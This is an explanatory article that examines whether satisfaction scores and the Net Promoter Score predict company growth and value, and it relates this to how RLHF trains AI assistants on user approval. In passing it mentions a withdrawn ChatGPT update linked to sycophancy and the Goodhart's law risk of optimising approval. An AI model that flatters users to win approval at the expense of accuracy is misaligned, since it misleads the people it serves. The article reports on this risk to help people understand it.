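# Do satisfaction scores predict outcomes, and what does that mean for training AI on user approval?

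## What satisfaction scores and approval signals measure

A satisfaction score is a number that a company or research firm calculates from customers' answers about how pleased they are with a product or service. AI assistants such as ChatGPT have a similar measure, the approval signal, which is any sign that a user liked a response, for instance a thumbs-up, a heart or a vote for one response over another. Both are cheap to collect, but the organisations that collect them mostly care about outcomes that are slower and more expensive to observe. A company wants to know whether it will grow, make a profit and keep its customers (retention), while an assistant's developer wants to know whether the answers were accurate and left the user better off.

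Marketing researchers have argued for two decades about how well satisfaction scores predict outcomes. The same question matters more for AI developers because they also use approval to train the assistant. Much of the argument depends on how people calculate these scores and whom they ask.

### Satisfaction ratings and the American Customer Satisfaction Index

The simplest satisfaction score comes from one question with a few possible answers, and most people say they are satisfied. In *Does patient satisfaction of general practice change over a decade?*, a study of two Australian patient surveys, more than 99% of respondents counted as satisfied with their doctor's practice after the researchers merged a four-point scale into two categories. Answers that vary so little cannot predict which patients will leave, even if satisfaction affects loyalty. The researchers built a substitute measure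 from twelve narrower questions.

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which a University of Michigan group started in 1994, is a more elaborate attempt to overcome this problem. Respondents rate three things from 1 to 10: their overall satisfaction, how far the product fell short of or exceeded their expectations, and how close it comes to their ideal product of that kind. ACSI takes a weighted average of the three answers, subtracts 1, divides by 9 and multiplies by 100, which gives a score from 0 to 100 (ACSI, 2005). The national score for the second quarter of 2026 was 76.1, according to ACSI's *Economic Alarm Bells are Blasting* (2026), which is equivalent to an average answer of a little under 8 out of 10.

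The designers choose the ACSI's weights so that the index correlates as strongly as possible, within some constraints, with respondents' answers in the same interview about how likely they are to buy again and how large a price change would alter that decision. They do this because an unweighted index might pick up things that please customers but that customers will not pay for. ACSI's *The Science of Customer Satisfaction* describes the loyalty measure built from these answers as a proxy for profitability, meaning a quantity measured in its place. A correlation between the ACSI and stated loyalty is therefore poor evidence that the index predicts anything, because the weights were chosen to produce it. Evidence has to come from what customers later do, or from company accounts.

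ACSI's *Building the Cross-Industry Index* reports more than 200,000 interviews a year, covering about 400 companies in about 40 industries, with respondents recruited at random by email. Even with that many interviews, a single company's score is fairly rough. In 2005, when most interviews were still by telephone, ACSI put the 90% margin of error at about 2 points either way for a typical manufacturer and 2.5 for a service company. Two rival service companies with scores three points apart might therefore have equally satisfied customers.

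### The Net Promoter Score

In 2003 the consultant Fred Reichheld proposed replacing all this with one question, and promoted the result as the one number a company needs to grow. Bain, the consultancy that promotes the method, words the question this way in its guide *Measuring Your Net Promoter Score*: "How likely are you to recommend us to a friend or colleague?" Customers answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who pick 9 or 10 are promoters, 7 or 8 passives, and 0 to 6 detractors. The Net Promoter Score (NPS) is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Reichheld chose the cut-offs by trying different ways of coding the answers in surveys of around 50 companies, and revealed little about how he did it, according to *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023).

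Suppose 100 customers answer, and 50 are promoters, 30 are passives and 20 are detractors. The NPS is 50 − 20 = 30. A company would also score 30 with 30 promoters, 70 passives and no detractors, or with 65 promoters, no passives and 35 detractors.

| Promoters | Passives | Detractors | NPS | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 | ±15.3 |
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | ±9.0 |
| 65 | 0 | 35 | 30 | ±18.7 |

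The NPS doesn't change when a customer's answer moves within a category. If all 20 detractors at the first company had answered 6 and then dropped to 0, the average answer would fall by 1.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, but the NPS would still be 30. If one customer moved from 8 to 9, the NPS would rise to 31.

The margins in the last column use a formula from *Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter Score'* by Rocks (2016), then at the survey firm Satmetrix. If each promoter counts as 1, each passive as 0 and each detractor as −1, the average is the NPS divided by 100. The variance of one answer is p + d − (p − d)², where p and d are the shares of promoters and detractors. For the first company that is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3², or 0.61. Dividing by the 100 respondents, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.153. The 95% margin is about 15 points either way, so the company's true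 score could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 45.

The example's variance of 0.61 is fairly typical. MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Comparing Net Promoter Scores* found the same average across 18 sets of NPS data. Comparing two surveys is harder because both have sampling error. With 100 respondents in each survey, the margin of error on the change is about 22 points, and reducing it to 5 would take almost 1,900 respondents per survey.

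In *The Net Promoter Score*, Dawes (2023) simulated drawing ten samples of 200 from a population whose opinions never changed. From one sample to the next, the average answer moved by about 2% and the NPS by about 10%, with the NPS ranging from 42 to 53. The fivefold gap is an unreliable measure of the extra noise, because percentage changes on scales with different zero points are not really comparable. The NPS also magnifies real differences along with the noise. Among six US financial brands in the same paper, average answers ranged from 8.3 to 8.7 and the NPS from 34 to 55. Still, a manager who sees the score drop from 51 to 42 will want an explanation, even though in the simulation such a drop was due only to random sampling.

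It is also unclear what a low answer means. Bain describes detractors as unhappy customers who account for more than 80% of negative word of mouth. Dawes objects that someone can be content with a new vacuum cleaner and still not plan to mention it to friends. He cites Romaniuk, Nguyen and East (2011), who found that 95% of people who said they would not recommend a brand did not recommend it, but that they did not criticize it either. Both claims could be true if detractors make most of the complaints even though most of them never complain, in which case "detractor" is a misleading name for most of the people it covers.

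In practice the NPS behaves much like a satisfaction score. Dawes reports a correlation of 0.92 between companies' NPS and their satisfaction scores in one study. The correlations he collects for individual customers are weaker, ranging from 0.34 to 0.82.

### How approval signals reach an assistant

Developers train assistants on approval, they use it to choose which version to release, and outsiders use it to rank finished models in public.

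The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. The process starts with a language model that has only been trained to continue text. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a convention on plant varieties. So developers first train the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, until it responds to questions in a usable form.

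Next they collect comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard rule that connects rewards to choices. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, then

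probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance is 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these predicted chances to the recorded choices. The predictions depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them. A reward of 4 has no meaning on its own, whereas a 9 out of 10 on a survey is at least supposed to mean that the customer is pleased. The reward only compares a response with others to the same prompt, so even the response with the highest reward may be bad.

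The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant responds to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to read these responses, because large sets of good human comparisons can be expensive to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. But the reward model only predicts what people would approve of, and their approval is itself a proxy for accuracy or benefit.

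In the textbook version, annotators working for the developer compare responses, but clicks from ordinary users can also serve as the signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which the company withdrew within days. Approval is never the only influence, and OpenAI says it also considers correctness, safety and adherence to its own written rules when choosing reward signals. Lambert treats RLHF as one stage of a longer process that now includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and he thinks preference training mostly affects style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

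Developers test candidate versions with A/B tests, live experiments in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the others keep the old one. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. User approval can determine whether the new version ships, though it doesn't change the model itself at this stage. A developer that keeps whichever version users like better, release after release, is still selecting for approval.

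Public rankings of AI models rest on votes. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one. The site uses these votes to rank the models, with the same kind of formula that links rewards to choices. Developers advertise their rankings, so they have a reason to care which answers visitors pick.

### Judging whether a score predicts an outcome

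Predictive validity is how well a score measured now predicts an outcome measured later. A single correlation is rarely enough to establish it, and readers can ask the same few questions about a study of furniture shops as about a study of chatbots.

To test whether a score predicts an outcome, researchers need to measure the score first. Lundmark and colleagues point out that Reichheld's growth figures ran from two years before the survey to one year after it, so growth may have made customers satisfied rather than resulted from their satisfaction. Measuring the score first only partly solves the problem. Dawes notes that growth tends to persist, so a company that grew last year and has a high score today may well grow next year even if the score contributes nothing.

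A study's findings can also depend on whether it uses the level of a score or its change. In mid-2026, the national ACSI was 76.1, which was above its 1994 baseline of 74.8 but down from 76.9 a year earlier. A finding about levels may not hold for changes. Changes are also noisier, as the NPS arithmetic shows, and a study that surveys too few people can miss a real relationship.

A study may compare different companies with each other, or it may follow each company over time. Dawes quotes Satmetrix figures that put the average NPS of US department stores at 62, hotels at 40 and health insurers at 13. If researchers pool those industries, a correlation between NPS and growth may reflect little more than differences between industries. Scores can also differ between groups of people for reasons other than satisfaction. Dawes cites a report by Seth and colleagues (2016) that Asian respondents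 tend to give low recommendation scores even to providers they are very satisfied with, because they could lose a friend over a bad recommendation. Following the same company or person over time removes these fixed differences, but not the effect of events that change both the score and the outcome.

Scores also depend on who answers. The ACSI's interviewers screen for recent buyers, so a company's score leaves out people who stopped buying from it long ago. In surveys that include non-customers, Dawes warns, a low answer may only mean that the respondent does not know the brand. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a worse selection problem, because they include only users who choose to click, and a developer cannot be sure that the others would have clicked the same way.

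Finally, a score may predict an outcome but add nothing to what a company already knows. Airbnb added the NPS question to its guest surveys in 2013. In the company's analysis, which Dawes summarises, guests who gave higher scores booked again more often. But once the analysts accounted for other factors, the score did not significantly improve their predictions of who would book again within a year.

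All of these questions are about prediction, and answering them would not show what happens to the outcome when people try to raise the score. The airlines JetBlue and Southwest have encouraged this by tying top managers' bonuses partly to the NPS, and RLHF does it by adjusting an assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly. A score may predict an outcome well only until people try to raise the score, a hazard that economists call Goodhart's law.

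## Company-level studies of recommendation scores and sales growth

In 2003, Reichheld claimed that a company's NPS predicts how fast the company will grow, and does so better than satisfaction ratings or any other question, so a company can drop the rest of its survey. Bain & Company's *One number to grow* (2005) similarly told executives that they could forecast their firm's growth relative to its competitors from the answers to a single question.

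The claim that the NPS predicts growth and the claim that it is the best predictor need separate evidence, because a score could predict growth reasonably well and still be no better than the satisfaction survey a company already runs. The evidence against the NPS being the best predictor is fairly strong. It is harder to judge whether it predicts growth at all, because most of the studies are small and their results conflict.

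### Reichheld's original evidence

Reichheld's scores came from Satmetrix, which bought lists of email addresses and invited the people on them to take a survey. His analysis covered about 50 companies in a dozen industries. Within each industry, he compared each company's NPS for 2001–2002 with its average growth rate from 1999 to 2002. He wrote that he had data on more than 400 companies, but Lundmark and colleagues could find only about 50 in the analysis, and Reichheld never released the full dataset. MeasuringU counted 40 companies in seven industries with figures in his article and his 2006 book, *The Ultimate Question*. The book's second edition omitted the appendix that contained most of these figures.

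A correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of figures are related, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in growth that the score accounts for. If R² were 100%, a company's growth could be calculated exactly from its score. In Reichheld's seven published industries, R² averaged 76%, and among US internet providers it was 93%, which is unusually high for survey data.

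Reichheld compared companies' sales growth from 1999 to 2002 with answers that customers gave in 2001 and 2002. The first of the three yearly steps in growth was over before anybody answered, as was much of the second, and only the last overlapped with most of the survey period. None of the growth came after the surveys. (Lundmark and colleagues count from the first survey year, so they give the window as two years before the survey to one year after.) Reichheld had shown that companies which had been growing had enthusiastic customers, but the growth may have come first, perhaps because companies used the extra money to pay for new shops and more staff.

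Dawes finds the same fault, revenue figures that predate the survey, in two studies that supporters could otherwise cite. One came from a British firm called the Listening Company, and the other, by Pingitore and colleagues (2007), covered airlines and car rental.

Each industry also had very few companies, fewer than six on average and only three among the internet providers. If scores and growth were unrelated, a comparison of three companies would still produce a correlation stronger than 0.71, positive or negative, half the time, and an R² of at least 93% about one time in six. Chance is a much less likely explanation for strong positive correlations in most of seven industries, so the relationship with past growth was probably real in the industries Reichheld chose to publish, but nobody outside the project knows the results for the others.

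### Comparisons with satisfaction scores

Reichheld's case for using one number depended on his claim that satisfaction had no consistent connection with customers' behaviour or with growth. But even by his own account, the recommendation question did not always rank first. It ranked first or second in 11 of 14 case studies.

Keiningham, Cooil and colleagues (2007) tested the claim in *A Longitudinal Examination of Net Promoter and Firm Revenue Growth*, published in the *Journal of Marketing*. They used more than 15,500 interviews about 21 firms from the Norwegian Customer Satisfaction Barometer, a national index similar to the ACSI. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the firm if a friend or business contact asked for advice. The researchers correlated the resulting scores and several rival measures with changes in revenue in each of five industries.

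Keiningham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between recommendation scores and revenue growth in banking, higher than for any other measure they tried. In petrol retailing the correlation was −0.45, so firms with better scores tended to grow more slowly. MeasuringU's review of the paper lists the other correlations as 0.86 for security systems, 0.08 for transport and −0.12 for home furnishings. Dawes gives the average across the five industries as 0.15 and calls it weak. When Keiningham and colleagues combined measures into models of revenue growth, their best model included no loyalty measure.

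The 15,000 interviews cover only three to five firms in each industry, by MeasuringU's count, and the reliability of the correlations depends on the number of firms. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if no relationship exists, and researchers conventionally want it below .05. The banking correlation of 0.40 had a p-value of .20, which is what 12 data points would give, and the petrol correlation of −0.45 had a p-value of .55, which is what four would give. With so few data points, both correlations are compatible with no relationship and also with quite a strong positive one. The rival measures were no more reliable. In home furnishings, the share of customers who gave the top satisfaction rating correlated 0.99 with growth, but when a researcher tries several measures on three or four firms, one of them will often fit almost perfectly.

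Keiningham and colleagues also re-examined Reichheld's published charts. They could find ACSI scores for the companies in three of his industries, and in two of the three the ACSI matched growth more closely than the NPS did, though the differences were not statistically significant. This is a bigger problem for Reichheld's argument than the Norwegian results, because the companies and growth figures came from his own charts. If satisfaction fits those figures about as well as recommendation does, they cannot support his statement that satisfaction has no connection with growth.

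Both sides had a commercial interest in the debate. Keiningham worked for Ipsos Loyalty, a survey firm that competed with Satmetrix. Reichheld, Bain and Satmetrix were to share ownership of the Net Promoter trademark, according to a note to Reichheld's article *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* in MIT Sloan Management Review. These interests are a reason to prefer data that other people can check, though they don't make either set of correlations wrong.

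The most frequently cited comparison, Morgan and Rego's *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics* (2006), has a different flaw. It used ACSI interviews from 1994 to 2000 and company accounts to test six customer measures against later business performance. The sample was much larger than the Norwegian one, with 80 companies according to the American Marketing Association's *Which Customer Metric Best Predicts Financial Performance*. Average satisfaction was the best predictor. According to a blog summary, *Morgan Rego study results* (2006), it was a statistically significant predictor of all six outcomes, and the variation it accounted for ranged from 5% in net operating cash flow to 16% in market share. The measure they labelled "net promoters" was not a significant predictor of any outcome. Morgan and Rego concluded that advice to rely on recommendations alone was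 misguided.

But the ACSI interviews did not include Reichheld's question. According to Lundmark and colleagues, the interviewers asked respondents whether they had discussed their experiences with anyone and whether they had complained, and Morgan and Rego had to work from those answers. Somebody who tells a colleague that her flight left on time has discussed her experience, but she may not intend to recommend the airline. Keiningham and colleagues, who had no reason to defend the NPS, raised this objection in *Net promoter, recommendations, and business performance*. They argued that Morgan and Rego's measure did not properly account for neutral talk, that the study had not examined the NPS at all, and that nobody could draw conclusions about the NPS from its results, though they praised the rest of the paper. Morgan and Rego's paper remains useful evidence that satisfaction predicts performance,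 but it provides very little evidence about whether the NPS does.

Later studies have mostly found that the Net Promoter Score (NPS) predicts company performance about as well as satisfaction measures do. Van Doorn, Leeflang and Tijs (2013), in *Satisfaction as a predictor of future performance*, compared the NPS with several satisfaction and loyalty measures, using data from Dutch customers and firms, and found it neither better nor worse than the others. Jaramillo, Deitz and colleagues (2024), in *Taking the measure of net promoter score*, found that the NPS and satisfaction each predicted differences in companies' financial performance when tested separately, with satisfaction explaining slightly more. Sauro and Lewis, in *A Report Card for the Net Promoter Score*, compared the NPS with the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) for 71 US companies in 12 industries. The NPS correlated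 more strongly with growth in seven industries and the ACSI in five. If each score were equally likely to lead in any industry, the NPS would lead in at least seven about 39% of the time.

These ties are unsurprising because satisfaction and recommendation scores are closely related, with a typical correlation of about 0.83 according to Sauro and Lewis. Two measures that similar will usually predict a third about equally well, and showing that one had a small advantage would take data from a great many companies. Jaramillo and colleagues found that people's answers to the NPS question corresponded to the word of mouth they reported in most product categories, though not all. That gives some support to the question as a measure of recommending, but it doesn't give a company a reason to drop its satisfaction survey.

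### Tests against later growth

A tie could mean that both scores predict growth or that neither does. Finding out requires comparing scores with later growth, which MeasuringU did for the companies Reichheld had studied. It searched old annual reports and press releases for the companies' growth after the survey, then calculated R² for the next two years and for a longer period of up to four years.

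| Industry | Growth Reichheld used | Next two years | Longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US personal computers | 68% | 27% | 75% |
| US life insurance | 86% | 39% | 4% |
| US airlines | 68% | 8% | 22% |
| US internet providers | 93% | 20% | 2% |
| US car rental | 28% | 8% | 8% |
| UK supermarkets | 84% | 76% | 79% |
| Korean car insurance | 68% | 48% | 12% |
| Average, as MeasuringU gives it | 76% | 38% | 30% |

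The fit fell by at least half when the scores were compared with future growth. The average of 38% also seems a little high, because MeasuringU's own averaging method gives about 33% for the seven figures in the column. Even so, a single survey question that predicted a third of the variation would be useful.

The results for individual industries are much less reassuring than the average. Among computer makers, R² rose from 27% to 75% as the period lengthened, while among life insurers it fell from 39% to 4%. There is no obvious reason why recommendation should matter more over longer periods in one industry and stop mattering in the other. Each industry had only a handful of companies, so one merger or sale could upset the result. During the period, IBM sold its computer business to Lenovo and American Airlines took over the bankrupt TWA. When MeasuringU studied US airlines again in 2013,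 it found a strong correlation between recommendation scores and later growth, but only after adjusting for a big merger. The adjustment may well have been right, but a researcher who had found a strong correlation without it might not have looked for an adjustment to make.

MeasuringU could only re-test the industries that Reichheld had published, which he presumably chose because they supported his case. Its researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 158 companies in 14 industries, excluding the original seven. Sauro and Lewis report that NPS had a correlation with growth of 0.35 over two years and 0.31 over four, so it accounted for 12% and 10% of the variation in growth. This is probably the best single estimate of how well the score predicts growth across ordinary industries, and it is about a third of the variation explained in Reichheld's industries.

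If scores and growth both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.35 means that the company with the higher NPS, of any two picked at random, will grow faster about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the 76% R² of Reichheld's charts, it would grow faster about 84% of the time. A 61% success rate might be useful to an investor choosing among hundreds of companies, but a manager with one company could not plan much around it.

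Part of even that advantage may come from past growth, which tends to continue. In Reichheld's industries, the NPS had an average correlation of 0.87 with a company's past growth. If past growth had a correlation of 0.4 with later growth, a figure assumed here for illustration, the NPS would have a correlation of about 0.35 with later growth (0.87 × 0.4) even if it added no information to last year's accounts. MeasuringU reports simple correlations, which don't adjust for past growth. Dawes cites a study of business customers in New Zealand by Mecredy, Wright and Feetham (2018), which found that the NPS correlated with past, present and future revenue, as would be expected if past performance tends to continue.

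In the Dutch study, Van Doorn and colleagues found that all their measures were equally good at predicting a firm's current sales growth and gross margins, but equally bad at predicting future growth and margins. None of the measures predicted current or future cash flow. One would expect a result like this if growth and happy customers merely tend to occur together.

Lundmark and colleagues tried to test the NPS more fairly than its early critics had. They asked Reichheld's exact question, on its 11-point scale, in online surveys of American adults between 2006 and 2015. After removing outliers, they had 53 observations of 30 companies, including airlines, carmakers, pharmacies and pet shops. Because it was unclear which years of growth the NPS should predict, they tested six measures of growth, controlling each time for industry and survey year.

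| Growth measured from | Growth measured to | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the survey (yearly average) | One year after | 0.17 | .18 |
| Two years before the survey (total) | One year after | 0.16 | .10 |
| One year before the survey | One year after | 0.14 | .37 |
| One year before the survey | Two years after | −0.03 | .90 |
| Year of the survey | One year after | −0.15 | .60 |
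| Year of the survey | Two years after | −0.11 | .50 |

Each coefficient is an estimate of how much faster a company with the best possible NPS (100) would grow than one with the worst (−100). A coefficient of 0.16 means 16 percentage points of extra growth over the whole period, or less than one point for a 10-point difference in NPS. None of the coefficients is statistically significant by the usual standard, so their signs are weak evidence, but the pattern is suggestive. The three positive coefficients are for periods that were at least half over by the time of the survey, and the coefficients for both periods starting in the survey year are negative.

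The researchers then tested other versions of the score. They counted only the 10s as promoters, and then everything from 7 up. They also used scales with five and seven labelled answers, which survey methodologists consider easier to use, and a method based on decision trees that can detect curved or otherwise irregular relationships. This method picked out certain survey years and whether the company made cars as predictors, but never the NPS. The most promising measure was a question about how many times people had actually recommended the company. It was positively related to three of the six versions of growth, though only one of those results was strong and the other two were marginal. Testing eight measures against six versions of growth gave 48 chances for a relationship to appear by coincidence, and Lundmark and colleagues say it is too early to rely on the finding.

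Their title states that the NPS "fails to predict revenue growth", which is more than the data can establish. Satisfaction and liking the company also failed to predict growth. This could mean that no customer survey predicts it, but the study may also have been too small to detect a correlation. If the true correlation is 0.35, a study of 30 independent companies will detect it slightly less than half the time. If all 53 observations counted as independent, the chance would be about three in four. The authors admit that their statistical power is weak, but reply that Reichheld needed only about 50 companies. That is a good answer to Reichheld, because a correlation as strong as his would be hard to miss in a sample of that size, but it does not rule out the modest correlation that Sauro and Lewis report.

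Some of the scores were also very imprecise. The first survey included 126 Alaska Airlines customers, whom the researchers split at random among four versions of the question. Around 31 people would therefore have answered the standard version, giving a margin of error of about 27 points either way if their answers varied by a typical amount. The analysis kept companies with as few as ten customers per version. Random error this large pulls correlations towards zero. Three of the five surveys also took place in 2008 and 2009, during a severe recession. The researchers reasonably argue that better-liked companies should then have lost less revenue than their rivals, which they did not.

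Other studies that Dawes collects are also inconsistent. Farooq and colleagues (2019) found a negative relationship between NPS and growth at three of four Pakistani telecommunications firms. Korneta (2018), studying Polish companies that sell to other businesses, and Jahnert and Schmeiser (2021), studying insurers, both found that a higher NPS was associated with higher profits but not with faster growth. Profit is a separate outcome, and Otto and colleagues pool studies of its relationship with satisfaction in a meta-analysis. Dawes calls the evidence on growth mixed, which seems right as long as "mixed" covers a range from no correlation to a modest one. The very strong correlations in his review come from studies that used past growth or a few selected industries. For example, Owen and Brooks (2008), who had links to Satmetrix, reported high correlations with later growth in two industries,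 although Satmetrix had data on dozens.

### Following the same brands over time

Most of these researchers compared companies with each other at a single point in time, but a manager who watches a score every quarter wants to know whether a rise in the company's own NPS means that sales are about to pick up. Baehre, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The use of Net Promoter Score (NPS) to predict sales growth*. They used 193,220 ratings of seven sportswear brands in the United States over 19 quarters to check whether each quarter's scores predicted sales growth in the next.

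They calculated the NPS in two ways. The first used only a brand's current customers, as Reichheld intended. The second used all potential customers, including people who did not buy the brand. Some companies now use this second version to track a brand's general health. For each version, they tested both the level of the score and its change.

The level of the NPS did not predict sales growth among either current customers or all potential customers. Changes in the NPS did predict growth, but only when measured among all potential customers, with a coefficient of 1.458. When a brand's NPS rose by one point more than it otherwise would have, its sales growth in the following quarter was about 1.5 percentage points higher on average. That is a large effect for a one-point change, but the model explained nearly as much of the variation in growth without the NPS. Adding it raised the adjusted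 R², which includes a penalty for each extra variable, from .322 to .350, a gain of just under three percentage points.

A brand manager could not safely apply the 1.458 coefficient to a single quarter's results. The ratings average about 1,450 per brand per quarter, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the change from one quarter to the next has a margin of nearly 6. A manager who saw a 6-point rise and multiplied it by 1.458 would expect almost 9 points of extra growth, but the whole rise might be sampling error. The relationship shows up only when researchers pool many quarters and brands.

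One reason the opinions of people who don't buy the brand could help predict sales growth is that a survey of current customers leaves out those who have left. The company in the earlier example has 50 promoters, 30 passives and 20 detractors. If 10 of the detractors leave, it loses a tenth of its customers, but its NPS rises from 30 to 44. A survey of all potential customers still includes the 10 who left, as well as people about to buy for the first time, who may matter a lot in sportswear. Scores from current customers are also noisier because they rest on only part of the sample, which could by itself account for some of the difference.

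Dawes has a less flattering explanation for the sportswear result, which is that people give low scores to brands they don't know. An advertising campaign that makes a brand better known will raise its NPS among all potential customers, and may also raise sales. NPS would then predict growth because it partly measures awareness, and asking people whether they know the brand might work just as well. Lundmark and colleagues also added non-customers to their analysis, and their predictions got no better or became weaker. This is a poor test of the sportswear result, however, because they looked at NPS levels over a year or more, and Baehre and colleagues found that levels did not predict growth. Nobody seems to have shown that the result holds beyond one industry and seven brands.

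MeasuringU's *The Effect of the Net Promoter Score on Sales* describes a study by Fiserova and colleagues that also found higher scores were followed by higher sales, this time within a single company. They studied 728 observations of 96 stores over four years at DFS, a British furniture retailer. The stores share much of their range and advertising, which removes many of the differences that confuse comparisons between companies. The effect grew and then faded over the five to ten months after the purchases in question. That delay is plausible for sofas, since a friend who hears a recommendation may not need a sofa for a while. The researchers estimated that if every store raised its NPS by one point and kept it there, the chain would sell about £3 million more a year, or roughly £31,000 per store.

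The DFS estimate is the closest thing here to a measure of how much a higher score increases sales. However, the researchers did not control what made the scores change. If a new manager kept the shop well stocked, customers would be happier and the shop would sell more sofas, but the later sales might come more from the better stock than from recommendations.

### Bain's current position

Bain & Company still links the Net Promoter Score (NPS) to growth, though more cautiously than before. Its teams compared competitors' scores with their organic growth, and *How the Net Promoter Score Relates to Growth* reports that NPS explained roughly 20% to 60% of the variation in growth in most industries. On average, the company with the highest NPS in an industry grew more than twice as fast as its competitors. Bain expects the relationship to be strongest in mature industries where customers can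 easily switch among many companies.

Bain's range starts fairly close to the 12% that Sauro and Lewis report but extends far above it. Better measurement could explain some of the gap, since Bain uses the same sampling method for every competitor. But Bain calls a company's NPS "a good indicator of its future growth" without giving the years of either the scores or the growth, so its figures may have the same timing problem as Reichheld's original charts. Bain's conditions are sensible, since an unhappy customer who cannot leave will go on paying, but they also let a defender of the NPS explain many negative results. Failure to find a link among Pakistani phone companies, for instance, might only show that customers there had few alternatives. Such results could count against Bain's claim only if Bain said in advance which industries should show the link.

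Bain also says that good customer relationships are necessary for profitable growth but not sufficient. Its example is HomeBanc, a US mortgage lender featured in Reichheld's *The Ultimate Question*, which had the highest NPS among mortgage banks and went bankrupt in the crisis of 2007. The case supports the claim that good relationships are not sufficient, but correlations cannot establish that they are necessary. Since 40% to 80% of the variation in growth is left unexplained, companies with poor scores could still grow quickly.

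Reichheld wrote in *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* that growth rates double, on average, with a 12-point rise in NPS. Bain's researchers had found a correlation, which does not show that a company would double its growth by raising its score 12 points. Other estimates of the growth associated with a 12-point increase vary widely. The two most favourable coefficients in Lundmark and colleagues' study imply roughly one and three percentage points of extra growth over three years, while the coefficient for sportswear brands implies more than 17 percentage points in the next quarter.

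## Company-level studies of satisfaction, profit and share prices

A company can please its customers and still not grow, for instance because its market is shrinking. There is a stronger theoretical reason to expect satisfaction to predict profit, since a company that keeps its customers doesn't have to spend money replacing them. Researchers have used the ACSI to test whether satisfaction predicts profit, cash flow and the value of a company's shares. Most have found a positive association, but on average it is weak. They still disagree about whether investors can beat the stock market by buying shares in companies with satisfied customers.

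### How satisfaction could make a company more valuable

Fornell, Mithas and colleagues (2006), in *Customer Satisfaction and Stock Prices*, argue that satisfied customers buy again, tolerate higher prices, recommend the company and need less persuading. They complain less and make fewer warranty claims. The company therefore earns more from each customer at a lower cost, and its cash flow is larger and steadier. Steadier cash flow makes the company less risky, so investors should be willing to pay more for its shares.

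Fornell, Morgeson and Hult (2016), in *Stock Returns on Customer Satisfaction Do Beat the Market*, give a formula for the value of repeat business:

value of current customers = m × r / (1 + i − r)

Here m is the yearly profit from current customers, r is the share who stay each year, and i is the discount rate, which accounts for money being worth less the later it arrives. If 75% of customers stay and the discount rate is 5%, the customers are worth 2.5 times the yearly profit. If 80% stay, they are worth 3.2 times, or 28% more. The same five-point gain is worth more to a company that already keeps most of its customers. Going from 90% to 95% raises the multiple from 6 to 9.5, while going from 40% to 45% raises it only from 0.62 to 0.75.

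The formula assumes that m stays the same, but a company may have to give up profit to satisfy its customers. Suppose it sells each customer a $100 product once a year and makes $10 on each sale. At 75% retention, each customer is worth $25. If the company cuts the price to $97.80 and retention rises to 80%, its profit per sale falls to $7.80 and each customer is worth $24.96. A price cut of about 2% cancels the gain from better retention, unless the lower price also attracts new customers.

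Higher satisfaction can also fail to raise profit for other reasons. Better service may require more staff, which is expensive in businesses such as hotels. A company already far ahead of its rivals may gain little from improving further, and a monopoly keeps its unhappy customers anyway. The average score can also rise because dissatisfied customers have left, as in the earlier NPS example. Even when spending on service pays off, accountants usually count the whole cost immediately, so profit may fall before it rises.

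### Cash flow and company value

Gruca and Rego (2005), in *Customer Satisfaction, Cash Flow, and Shareholder Value*, found that satisfaction was associated with faster growth and less variability in future cash flow. Fornell and colleagues report that one extra ACSI point went with a 7% increase in cash flow, which is large for one point on a 100-point scale. Some of that increase may come from better products or management, which could raise both satisfaction and cash flow.

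Anderson, Fornell and Mazvancheryl (2004) measured company value with Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A company with a q of 2 is worth twice what its assets would cost to replace, and customer loyalty might account for some of the difference. According to a summary by Fornell and colleagues, the 2004 study found a strong relationship between satisfaction and q even after controlling for fixed differences between companies. *Customer satisfaction, earnings and firm value* also reports a positive relationship between the ACSI and q, beyond the effect of earnings.

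Fornell and colleagues compared ACSI scores with stock market values, using 601 yearly observations from 1994 to 2002. Among companies with similar assets and liabilities, a 1% higher ACSI score went with a 4.6% higher market value. For the average company in the sample, worth $26 billion, that is about $1.2 billion. Adding ACSI scores to the model increased the share of variation in market value that the model explained from 61% to 70%.

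This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted for the year but not for the industry. A food company with a famous brand may have happier customers than an electricity company and may also be worth more relative to its assets, for reasons largely unrelated to satisfaction. The researchers also used satisfaction scores and market values from the same year, so success may have come before satisfaction, as with Reichheld's growth figures.

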